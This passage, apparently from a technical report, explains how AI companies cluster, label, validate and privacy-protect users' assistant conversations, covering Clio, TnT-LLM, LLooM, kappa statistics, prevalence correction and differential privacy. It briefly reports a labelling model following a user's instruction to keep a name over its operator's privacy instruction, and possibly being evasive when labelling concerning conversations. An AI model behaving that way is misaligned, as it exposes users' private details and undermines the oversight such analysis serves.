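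Wan and colleagues compared TnT-LLM with a method closer to Clio's, in which k-means grouped the conversations and a model named the groups. The clusters captured domains fairly well but often missed intent. This makes sense because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter. A question about what inflation is and a request for an essay on inflation are likely to have similar embeddings, even though one user wants an explanation and the other wants an essay written.

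Clustering therefore seems better for finding thousands of narrow topics in a very large sample, and TnT-LLM for producing a short list of intents that a team wants to reuse. A short list has little room for rare behaviour, though. Something that happens in one conversation in a thousand would appear about six times in Microsoft's drafting sample, probably in six different batches, and the list is limited to 25 categories.

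A more serious gap for safety work is that Microsoft's list has no categories for misuse, because a filter removed every conversation flagged as harmful or inappropriate before drafting began. The filter was meant to spare annotators from seeing those conversations, which was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a safety team that adopted the list would have to add misuse categories by hand.

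Batching the summaries differently could help with rare topics. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) uses a version of TnT-LLM that first groups the summaries with k-means and then fills each batch from every cluster in turn. Small clusters are therefore overrepresented in the batches, which gives uncommon topics a better chance of being noticed. Drafting stops when the model's score for the list has not improved for three rounds.

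### Categories with a written test

Topic models can produce names that are correct but not very informative to an analyst. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a standard topic model that returned "women, power, female" for a set of toxic online comments. Their own system, LLooM, produced categories they call concepts, such as "Dismissal of women's concerns". Each concept comes with a written test, in this case "Does the example dismiss or invalidate women's fears, concerns, or experiences?"

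LLooM first uses a cheap model to extract quotations from each text and condense them into a few short bullet points. It pools the bullet points from all the texts and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and, unlike k-means, can leave outliers unassigned. A stronger model then proposes concepts that fit at least part of each cluster. Finally, a model checks every text against every concept, rating the match from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Texts that match no concept, or only broad concepts that match at least half the texts, can go through the process again.

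One text can match several concepts, which suits conversations that cover more than one topic. A written test can also detect a difference that has little effect on an embedding. Suppose two people ask for help with a gap in their CVs, and one wants to explain it honestly while the other wants the assistant to make up a job. Summaries of the two conversations may be nearly identical, and k-means could easily put them in the same cluster. A test for whether the user wants a false statement would separate them.

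Analysts have more control over LLooM than over Clio's automatic steps. They can give LLooM a theme to focus on, write their own concepts, and merge or split the ones it proposes. One researcher who tried LLooM started with a concept for posts about policy and narrowed it to posts that blamed policy for a crisis.

LLooM's main drawback is the cost of applying every test to every text. An average run cost $1.44, and scoring made up about 80% of that. The runs used at most 200 texts, so the price was at least 0.7 cents per text, roughly 15 times Clio's published estimate. Scoring a million conversations against twenty concepts would require 20 million judgments. Lam and colleagues also note that results vary from one run to the next. LLooM is probably most useful for closely examining a few hundred conversations, such as a cluster that already worries the safety team.

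### Lists written in advance

A company that already knows its categories can put the whole list in a prompt. For the ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues adapted their 24 categories from a classifier that OpenAI's research teams were already using to see which capabilities people ask for. They used GPT-5 mini to label each selected message, and gave it up to ten earlier messages as context. A message such as "10 more" would be impossible to classify without that context, but is clearly a request for more ideas when it follows a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

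Much of the work is writing definitions that separate similar cases. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish Seeking Information from Practical Guidance by asking whether the answer should be the same for everyone. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is Seeking Information, while a request for a training plan for a particular runner is Practical Guidance.

The prompt also needs categories for messages that don't fit any of the others. In the copy that cipherself posted in *openai classifier prompts*, the labeller chooses "other" when the request is clear but missing from the list, and "unclear" when it cannot tell what the user wants. Keeping the two separate is useful because growth in "other" probably means the list needs a new category, whereas growth in "unclear" may only mean that the labeller needs more of the conversation.

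Companies can also use an existing list of categories. OpenAI and Microsoft both classify conversations with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes 332 mid-level work activities. This lets them compare AI use with the work people do in the wider economy and, to some extent, compare their results with each other's. But O*NET describes jobs, so it is poorly suited to classifying conversations about loneliness or requests for help with a crime.

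Because a list of 332 activities is long for one prompt, Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* used embeddings to narrow it to the 20 most likely activities, and a model picked the matches from those. Users' goals matched an average of 1.68 activities per conversation. When a conversation matched several, the researchers divided its weight equally, so two activities would each count as half a conversation. This records additional activities without making the shares add up to more than 100%.

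The same researchers dropped any activity that made up less than 0.05% of the total because it might be a labelling error. This rule is sensible in a study of office work, but in a search for misuse it could remove the behaviour the team was looking for.

### Microsoft's mixed taxonomy

Microsoft's researchers could not read conversations from M365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant, so they ran TnT-LLM on WildChat to discover intent categories. They then merged these with the product managers' categories. The final taxonomy has broad intents, such as Information Inquiry and Content Refinement, and narrower ones beneath them.

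WildChat has little to do with office life, so the product managers' list was meant to make the categories fit the product. The category for meetings, for example, presumably came from that list. But if employees use the assistant in a way that WildChat's users did not and the managers did not expect, the taxonomy will have no category for it. Running TnT-LLM on Copilot's own conversations, with only the finished category names leaving the secure system, would be a useful check for such gaps.

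The researchers wrote the classification prompt by repeatedly showing the model WildChat examples it had classified correctly or incorrectly, until its results stopped improving. The finished system picks one user message at random from each conversation and reads three others for context. GPT-4.1 mini first chooses a broad intent, then a narrower one within it. Choosing from two short lists is easier than choosing from one long list, but if the broad intent is wrong, the narrower one will be too.

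In a sample of 175,274 messages from February 2026, Information Inquiry and Content Refinement together made up almost 60%. About 8% were ambiguous or fit no listed category. That share is large enough to contain several uses that nobody has named, and looking for them by running Clio or TnT-LLM on those messages alone would take little compute.

### Merging and splitting

Models now suggest most of the merges, but people still have to decide whether a merge suits their purpose. Suppose the cluster of history quizzes contains 600 conversations with students who want answers and 400 with teachers who are writing questions. A team that studies education may be happy to keep all 1,000 together, because they concern the same subject and kind of text.

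A team that wants to know how often people use the assistant to cheat would split the cluster and group the 600 students with people asking for answers in chemistry, law and every other subject. Neither arrangement is more correct, and no clustering algorithm can determine which to use, because that depends on what the team plans to do with the categories.

Renaming the categories won't be enough if the summaries leave out who was taking a test. The team would have to go back to the first step, ask a new facet question and pay for another run. It is cheaper to try the question on a few hundred public conversations first and check whether the summaries include the details needed for the later decision.

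## Checking whether the labels are right

A category can have a sensible name and still contain many conversations that don't belong in it. The obvious check is to compare the labels with the conversations, but the system is meant to spare people from reading them. To check Clio's labels, Tamkin and colleagues had staff read a small sample of real conversations and had Claude write thousands of artificial ones whose topics Anthropic already knew.

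### Clio's accuracy in 2024

The reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged whether Claude's summary of each was accurate. Half were randomly selected from the Free and Pro plans, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, 98% for flagged conversations and 93% for random ones. The 93% figure is the relevant one for a study of ordinary use, but it comes from only 100 conversations, so the true rate could be about 86% to 97%.

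A summary could pass this test and still leave out what a team needs, as the summary of the history quiz did.

Claude and the reviewers also rated the same 200 conversations for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. The correlation compares only the order, so it can be high even if Claude consistently gives higher scores than the reviewers. The result supports using the scores to decide which clusters to look at first, but not using them to report what share of conversations are seriously harmful. The sample probably also raised the correlation, because half of it was already under suspicion. Conversations in ordinary traffic differ much less in harmfulness, since nearly all of them are harmless.

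The reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. They judged the titles accurate for 99% of the clusters of random conversations and 96% of the clusters of flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were usually too vague about the type of harm. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as putting a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

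The 3% counts only conversations that were placed in a cluster where they didn't belong. Reviewers did not check whether a cluster was missing conversations that had been placed elsewhere. Suppose a cluster about forging references contains 100 conversations and 97 of them fit. If Clio put another 97 such requests in clusters about job applications, the cluster would still score 97% while missing half of the requests to forge references.

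The artificial conversations test this better because the correct topic is known for each one. Anthropic's staff wrote 20 ordinary topics and 18 concerning ones, and Claude wrote about 19,500 conversations for each set. Clio summarised and clustered these as usual, then assigned each cluster to one of the original topics. It put 94% of the ordinary conversations under the right topic, but only 84% of the concerning ones.

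The error rate was almost three times as high on the topics that matter most to a safety team. Tamkin and colleagues offer several explanations but do not work out how much each contributed. Claude may have been evasive when labelling or writing the concerning conversations, and some of the topics overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Evasive labelling would cause similar mistakes on real traffic, but badly written test conversations would only raise the error rate in the test.

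Clio was given the list of topics for the last step, so these figures don't show that it would have found the same topics on its own. When Anthropic let it create its own top-level categories, the researchers judged the results by eye. Most looked sensible, but a large share of the questions about geopolitics went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Requests for help with cheating mostly went into categories about cheating or fraud. Claude wrote those requests, and the students it invented presumably made their intentions clearer than the real person who pasted in a quiz question.

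### Agreement beyond chance

When Chatterji and colleagues checked the ChatGPT study's labels on WildChat, they found that the model's guesses correlate highly with those of people who follow the same prompt. The usual measure for this kind of comparison is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

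Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 conversations as harmful, but only one conversation is on both lists. They agree on that one and on 91 harmless ones, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so κ is only 0.16. If each reviewer had marked 50 conversations as harmful and they had again agreed on 92, p_e would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.84. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but the first pair rarely agree on which conversations are harmful.

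A review of the ChatGPT study's methods on the blog Thoughtful Technologist gives the sample size as 149 conversations. The human labellers agreed moderately on the topic of a conversation (κ = 0.46), but their agreement on interaction quality was close to chance (κ = 0.13). Interaction quality records whether the user's next message shows satisfaction with the reply.

A sample of 149 conversations can show whether the labeller broadly works, but it is too small to show whether the labeller is accurate on any particular small category. With 24 categories, the average is about six conversations per category. Relationships and Personal Reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, so at that rate the sample would have included about three conversations from that category.

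The 0.13 agreement between human readers is a more serious problem. Chatterji and colleagues report that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. But if two people who read the same exchange can barely agree on whether it was good or bad, there is no reliable answer to score the model against, and a better model would not fix that.

Other studies also suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes labels for whether a query related to the user's job. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes labels for whether a user's message to a model was collaborative or directive. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the two authors judged whether the task in a WildChat conversation was completed.

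| Study | Question | Items | κ between people | κ between model and people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When Less Is More* | Is this about work? | 1,000 | 0.872 | 0.815 |
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Is the user collaborating or directing? | 100 | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Is the task complete? | 300 | 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.12 |

(The first two studies had three human raters and used Fleiss' kappa between them, a version for more than two people.)

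In the third study, the researchers concluded that the model was mostly detecting instead whether the conversation contained a task concrete enough to complete. A user who only writes "Hi", for example, has not set one. This explanation for the poor score is useful because it suggests splitting the question in two.

Even a clear question has borderline cases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella hand-labelled 194 conversations as work, coursework or personal, after dropping ambiguous cases, and their labels agreed with the model's with a κ of 0.82. The model's most common error, made 15 times, was labelling personal conversations as work, often because people had used professional-sounding language for a private matter. That error would inflate the share of work, so a larger sample can't be expected to correct it.

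More context can make labels more accurate. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes a labeller that summarised all of a user's conversations before labelling each one. This improved its performance substantially, and it reached a κ of 0.743 against the human consensus. But a company that did this would have to build a profile of every user in the sample, which is a serious drawback.

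### What raw agreement hides

Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports raw agreement rather than kappa to validate its labels for emotional conversations. Three people first labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 independently. They agreed with Claude 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation and 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. If Claude pushed back in a tenth of the conversations, a labeller that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time.

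The pilot work before this test was probably more valuable than the scores. Two rounds on WildChat showed that psychotherapy and counselling overlapped too much to separate, so Anthropic merged them. The raters also struggled to agree on a single topic for each conversation, because someone describing a bad week at work might want career coaching and advice about a colleague while showing signs of burnout. Anthropic then let a conversation have several topics.

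Measured agreement also depends on the mix of conversations in the test sample. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. One author agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. Reweighting the results to match how often the model used each label across the whole dataset raised the estimates to 72% and 81%, respectively. The estimates rose because the most common label counted for more, not because the labels had improved, and the author who had agreed less with the model now appeared to agree more.

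Some conversations never receive a label. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the labelling model failed on conversations that exceeded its input limit and sometimes gave answers in an unusable format. Its average accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 83.8% agreement between people, covers only the conversations it labelled. If the missing conversations are mostly long, the results will underrepresent what people do in long conversations.

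A validation result applies to a particular prompt, model and set of conversations, and changing any of them calls for at least a small new test. People tend to rely on good scores more broadly than that. OpenAI reused the ChatGPT study's prompts for Signals, and asks readers to treat the results as inferred categories. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also reused the prompts, without a new manual check, on the grounds that the earlier work had validated them.

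### Questions that produce their own answers

In 2026 outside researchers ran into these problems when studying Claude's traffic. Anthropic's pilot let three groups design their own studies: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers received only category descriptions and counts.

People outside Anthropic could not check an answer against its conversation, so the company published guidance in August 2026 on how to read the results. Anthropic first warns about questions that force an answer. If someone asks Claude what the assistant did wrong in each of 1,000 conversations, Claude will name 1,000 faults, even if the assistant did nothing wrong in 950 of them. Clio then groups the faults, and the result looks like evidence of widespread failure.

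Anthropic's remedy for forced answers is to let the model respond with something like "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and cluster only the conversations it flags. Forcing an answer is less of a problem when the question applies to nearly every conversation. Chatterji and colleagues added an "uncertain" option to their prompt and got results similar to those without it.

Cluster names can also exaggerate how harmful the conversations are. Anthropic's prompts already favor harmful descriptions, and Claude's tendency to find some problem adds to this. According to the guidance, ordinary legal help may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may be labeled "overconfidence". The name also tends to reflect the worst conversations in the cluster. Suppose a cluster contains 4,000 conversations, and most of the users asked how long a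 landlord can keep a deposit. If the cluster is named "uncredentialed legal advice", an analyst could easily report 4,000 failures.

Cluster sizes are a risky way to estimate how common a type of request is, even when the cluster names are fair, because the sizes change from one run to the next. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure prevalence, the true share of conversations that belong to a category, and then using clusters to see what each category contains.

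The 2024 accuracy tests used questions about the topic of a conversation, not about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Anthropic's guidance also says nobody should cite the figures from those tests for labels of Claude's behavior or the user's feelings.

This affects the pilot's own findings. The Oxford group reported that warmth from Claude correlated with more positive feelings in users. That may well be true, but Claude judged both from the same transcript. If a friendly exchange makes the labeller more likely to rate both sides highly, some of the correlation will come from the labeller. A good test would be to have people rate each side separately, with the other hidden.

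### When a question works on public data only

Anthropic's researchers usually refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and had one last chance to revise the questions before the full run.

Anthropic says that some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which it attributes to WildChat's casual and creative conversations. Suppose a researcher asks, "How did the user react to the assistant's draft?" In a dataset full of stories and poems, there is usually a draft. A user debugging a server crash may never receive one, but the labeller still has to answer, so it might treat the first suggested fix as a draft and the user's next error message as criticism.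 Testing on WildChat would not reveal this problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that WildChat overstates how common programming is, so a classifier's average score there depends too much on how well it handles code.

Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing the data. They removed all the results for one Oxford question because they strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions. Manual review can reveal such errors when the descriptions look odd, but it would probably miss a badly worded question that produces plausible categories.

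Reading even 50 of the real conversations would be a much stronger check. Outside researchers can't do that, but Anthropic's authorised staff could do it for them and report only how often the labels were right.

### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

A classifier with fixed categories still makes mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, its wrong flags can outnumber its correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag.

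Suppose users ask the model to invent a job for a CV in 1% of 100,000 conversations, and a classifier for these requests has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for an invented job | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Does not | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 97.9% of conversations correctly. But it flags 2.9% of them, almost three times the share that actually contain the behaviour, and about 69% of those flags are wrong. Harmless conversations are so common that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

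If the two rates are known, a simple formula recovers the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 / 0.88, which is 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical screening tests.

But nobody knows the specificity exactly. Suppose reviewers read 500 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 10. They would estimate the specificity at 98%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 96.4% to 98.9%. The formula gives a prevalence of 2.0% at the upper end of that range and a negative number at the lower end. The reviewers would have to read about 75,000 harmless conversations to estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

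Sensitivity matters less here. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. But sensitivity is hard to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about ten true cases.

The formula also assumes that both rates are the same in the test data and in real traffic. If a team measures them on WildChat and Claude's users write differently, the correction may make the estimate worse. For a label on which people barely agree, such as interaction quality, the idea of a true prevalence makes little sense.

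### Combining model labels with human ones

A more direct approach is to let the model label everything, have people label a random sample of the same conversations, and use the differences to correct the total. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimate = average model label over all conversations + average of (human label − model label) over the sample

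Suppose a model labels 24% of 100,000 conversations as writing. People then read a random sample of 1,000 conversations and label 230 of them as writing, while the model had labelled 250 of the same 1,000 as writing. The model's figure for the sample is 2 percentage points too high, so subtracting 2 points from 24% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

This makes the estimate more precise. If the people and the model disagreed on 60 of the 1,000 conversations, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points using the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching the smaller margin with only human labels would take nearly 3,000 of them.

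For rare behaviour, the simple version can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. This would happen with the CV classifier above, because the model's false alarms add so much noise. A team would do better to concentrate human reading on the flagged conversations. Design-based supervised learning allows this if the team sets and records each conversation's chance of being selected for reading. The method then weights each human correction by the inverse of that chance.

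Suppose reviewers read a third of the 2,880 flagged conversations and one in a hundred of the others, about 1,930 in total. Among the flagged ones they find 660 false alarms. Each represents three, so they subtract 1,980. Among the others they would expect to find about one missed case, which represents a hundred, so they add 100. Their estimate is 2,880 − 1,980 + 100 = 1,000 conversations, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to how many missed cases they find. It would be 900 if they found none and 1,200 if they found three.

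All of this requires people to read some of the private conversations. A personal blog post on the ChatGPT study notes that the study could not use prediction-powered inference because nobody read the messages, and raises the possibility that researchers will return to survey sampling and ask people for consent. That would help, although people who agree may have less to hide. For its 2025 labels, Anthropic read conversations that users had chosen to send in, for example with feedback or bug reports, and these are not very typical either. A small random sample, read by the few staff who already have permission, would give much better corrections, and the 2024 review of Clio shows that Anthropic can do this.

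### How labelling errors change conclusions

Accurate percentages matter most when they are being compared. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 1% in both health and coding conversations, but the classifier's specificity is 96% for health and 98% for coding. It will flag 4.9% of health conversations and 2.9% of coding ones. A larger sample will make this false difference look more certain without correcting it.

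In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one that the reference labels supported. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tested, and half were wrong with small models.

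Most of the errors were failures to detect a real difference. The risk of error depended strongly on the task, ranging from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models when classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Careful prompt wording made surprisingly little difference. The risk also didn't correlate with how well people agreed on the labels, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that a comparison will be correct.

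These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably mislabel less. The hypotheses concerned whether a difference was statistically significant. Safety teams ask similar questions, such as whether a new model flatters users more than the old one, or whether misuse is more common in one product than another. The 31% does not apply to a simple statement such as "24% of messages are about writing". Conclusions near the threshold of significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

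Baumann and colleagues also tried to get wrong answers on purpose. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. A company that studies its own product has an interest in some answers over others, so it should choose the model and the prompt before it sees any results, and publish every combination it tried.

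Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With just 100 of them and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% for a mix of human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method reduced false positives to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A team that wants to announce that its new model is more honest should worry about false positives, whereas a team looking for early signs of a new kind of misuse may prefer to tolerate some.

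### A checking procedure

Suppose a company wants to know how often people ask its assistant to invent a job for a CV. It could work in this order:

1. Write the question, with examples on both sides of the line. Someone has to decide whether stretching a real job by two months counts. The permitted answers should include "no" and "can't tell".
2. Have three people separately label the same 50 public conversations about CVs, then compare their answers. If kappa is low, ask something narrower, such as whether the user names an employer they admit they never worked for.
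3. Choose the model and the prompt, and test them on public conversations that nobody used while writing the question. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* reports nearly identical results on its development and validation sets, which is a good sign that the prompt had not been tailored to the examples.
4. Run the labeller on real traffic and count the conversations it failed to label. Authorised staff should then read random selections from the "yes", "no" and "can't tell" groups without seeing the labels, and record what fraction of each group they read.
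5. Calculate the corrected share and its margin of error. If the range includes zero, the company can say how many real cases the reviewers found, but shouldn't publish a percentage.
6. Look for cases that the category misses by asking a broader question. For its emotional categories, Anthropic separately asked whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant, and 86% of those that were had also landed in one of its six categories. It then used Clio to look at the mismatches, which were often medical questions, dream interpretation and poetry analysis that it had meant to exclude. For CVs, asking whether the user wants any false statement about themselves might turn up invented degrees and referees.
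7. Repeat the count with a second wording and a model from another company. If the corrected share moves from 1% to 3%, publish both figures and have people read the conversations on which the two labellers disagree.

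## Protecting users while analysing their conversations

Checking labels more thoroughly means letting people read more of users' private conversations. But even if nobody reads the transcripts, the results can identify users. If the woman with the gap in her CV had worked for a small firm in a small town, a cluster title that mentioned the firm and a sick father would identify her to anyone who knew her. Anthropic tries to prevent this with several imperfect filters in a row, and measures what gets through. One Google system adds random noise to its results, which lets Google prove a limit on how much they reveal about any one conversation.

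### Clio's four layers

In the 2024 version of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues put four protections between a conversation and an analyst:

1. When the labeller summarises a conversation, its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details.
2. Clio discards every cluster below the aggregation threshold. The threshold counts accounts as well as conversations, so one person who has 200 conversations about the same lawsuit can't create a visible cluster.
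3. The model that names and describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model, the auditor, reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

The labeller makes mistakes, such as writing "England" in its summary of the history quiz. A later step is meant to catch most of them. If one summary in a hundred contains somebody's name, the name probably won't appear in a description of all hundred. But three of the four layers depend on a language model recognising private information, so a detail that one model overlooks may get past the others as well. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the remaining risks.

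Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* that the prompt Anthropic published for describing clusters contains no instruction to omit private information.

The auditor scores text from 1 to 5. Anthropic treats scores of 1 and 2 as private and accepts anything from 3 upwards.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Anthropic's example |
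| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request for résumé advice, with the résumé pasted in |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of other information | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for lists and sets in the programming language Python |

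### How much gets through

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at three stages. It rated about 10% of the raw conversations as private, and about 1.5% of the labeller's summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The finding of zero leaks is less certain than it looks, because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If the 5,000 conversations formed 50 clusters of 100, there could still be no leaks in the sample even if the true leak rate were nearly 6% of clusters. The finding also assumes that the auditor didn't miss any leaks.

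Anthropic tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, and it classified 98% of them correctly. Of these descriptions, 607 were harmless and came from a real Clio run. People and models made the other 630 by adding invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, to harmless descriptions.

This is a reasonable test of whether the auditor detects a name or an address, but a weaker test of whether it detects unusual combinations of ordinary facts, which can identify someone just as well. The examples were also all cluster descriptions, so the test tells us little about the auditor's accuracy on raw conversations and summaries, where the 10% and 1.5% figures come from.

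A bigger problem is that Anthropic used the same auditor to remove leaks and to count them. Any kind of leak the auditor can't recognise will get through and be missing from the count. The staff who read 200 conversations to check the summaries could have marked identifying details at the same time, giving an independent count.

### Names that models miss

Pham and colleagues looked for one such blind spot. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. The surname Adomite, for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They put the names into short passages where each could refer to a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the personal details. The models found 20–40% fewer of these names than of common American first names.

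They then ran Clio's published prompts on invented conversations in which a user asked the assistant to rephrase a passage. The summaries kept 3.9% of the unusual names. When the user also told the assistant to keep the name exactly as written, the rate rose to 18.2%, because the labeller sometimes followed the user's instruction instead of Anthropic's. Users often write such instructions without meaning any harm. The summaries kept about 7.6% of common names in both cases, mostly because some of them, like Austin and Virginia, are also places.

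The auditor would have caught many of these leaks. It gave summaries with leaked unusual names an average score of 2.28, which is a failing score, but those with names that resemble minerals averaged 3.35, which is a pass. Most of the leaked names would probably never reach a cluster description, since a name from one conversation would appear in only one of the dozens of summaries behind it. Still, people with unusual names get less protection, and they have no way of finding out. Later generations of models mostly found more of the names, so the gap may be narrower now.

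### What a minimum size costs

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often private details leak when cluster descriptions quote users directly. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of them. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%). Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so this rate does not apply to it, but the risk is serious for anyone who illustrates a cluster with a few real messages.

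Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to delete anything that looked like an identifier. Unsurprisingly, no planted strings leaked, because he had given the software patterns that matched them. The software would have missed an identifying description such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup".

These protections reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, but the number of planted strings in the conversations behind them fell only from 1,835 to 1,699. The missing clusters therefore held only about 7% of the conversations. So a minimum cluster size hides rare behaviour but has little effect on the general picture of what people use an assistant for.

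### Two formal definitions of privacy

Clio's aggregation threshold resembles an older idea called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 other rows on the details that an outsider could use to recognise someone, such as age, sex and postcode. Suppose a hospital publishes a table with k set to 5, and exactly five rows describe women in their forties in one postcode. A neighbour of one of these women can't tell which row is hers, but if all five rows list depression as the diagnosis, he still learns that she was diagnosed with it.

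Even this limited protection is hard to apply to free text. Software can count how many rows of a table share the same values because the columns are fixed, but any phrase in a sentence might identify someone. Even when a cluster contains 100 conversations, the model may have taken an identifying phrase in its description from just one of them.

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the results. Suppose x and x′ are two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A process M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

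Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The same must hold with x and x′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and it can be zero.

To publish a count this way, a company adds random noise to it. Suppose 100 conversations concern career gaps, including the one from the woman with the CV. With ε set to 1 and a standard kind of noise, the published count will be within 3 of the true one about 97% of the time. The chance of publishing exactly 100 is 46%. Without her conversation, the true count would be 99, and the chance of publishing 100 would be 17%. The first chance is e (about 2.7) times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. Someone who sees 100 therefore learns very little about whether she was included.

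Large privacy budgets (ε) allow much more leakage. Suppose a user's former employer thinks there is a 1% chance that her conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, results with an ε of 0.04 can raise his estimate to at most 1.04%, while an ε of 5 could raise it to 60%. These are upper limits, and actual leakage may be far lower.

It is hard to prove that descriptions written by a language model meet this definition. If the model reads the woman's summary, it might write "after caring for a parent", a phrase it would be very unlikely to use otherwise. A proof would have to limit this difference in probability for every phrase the model could write. Tamkin and colleagues considered k-anonymity and differential privacy too difficult to apply to Clio's detailed descriptions, and relied on tests instead.

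### How Urania obtains a guarantee

Google's system gets around this difficulty by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
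3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the noisy count is too low.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. Another model reads only those keywords and writes a title and description.

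The last step needs no noise, because computing something from a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee unless the computation also uses the original data. The model in step 5 can't reveal the woman's name, even if it is bad at recognising names, because it never sees her conversation. The guarantee would also still hold if the model changed, whereas Anthropic has to test Clio's filters again whenever it replaces a model.

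The keyword list also needs protection, because a list made from private conversations could include someone's name. Liu and colleagues tried both building the list with noisy counts and taking it from the public WildChat conversations.

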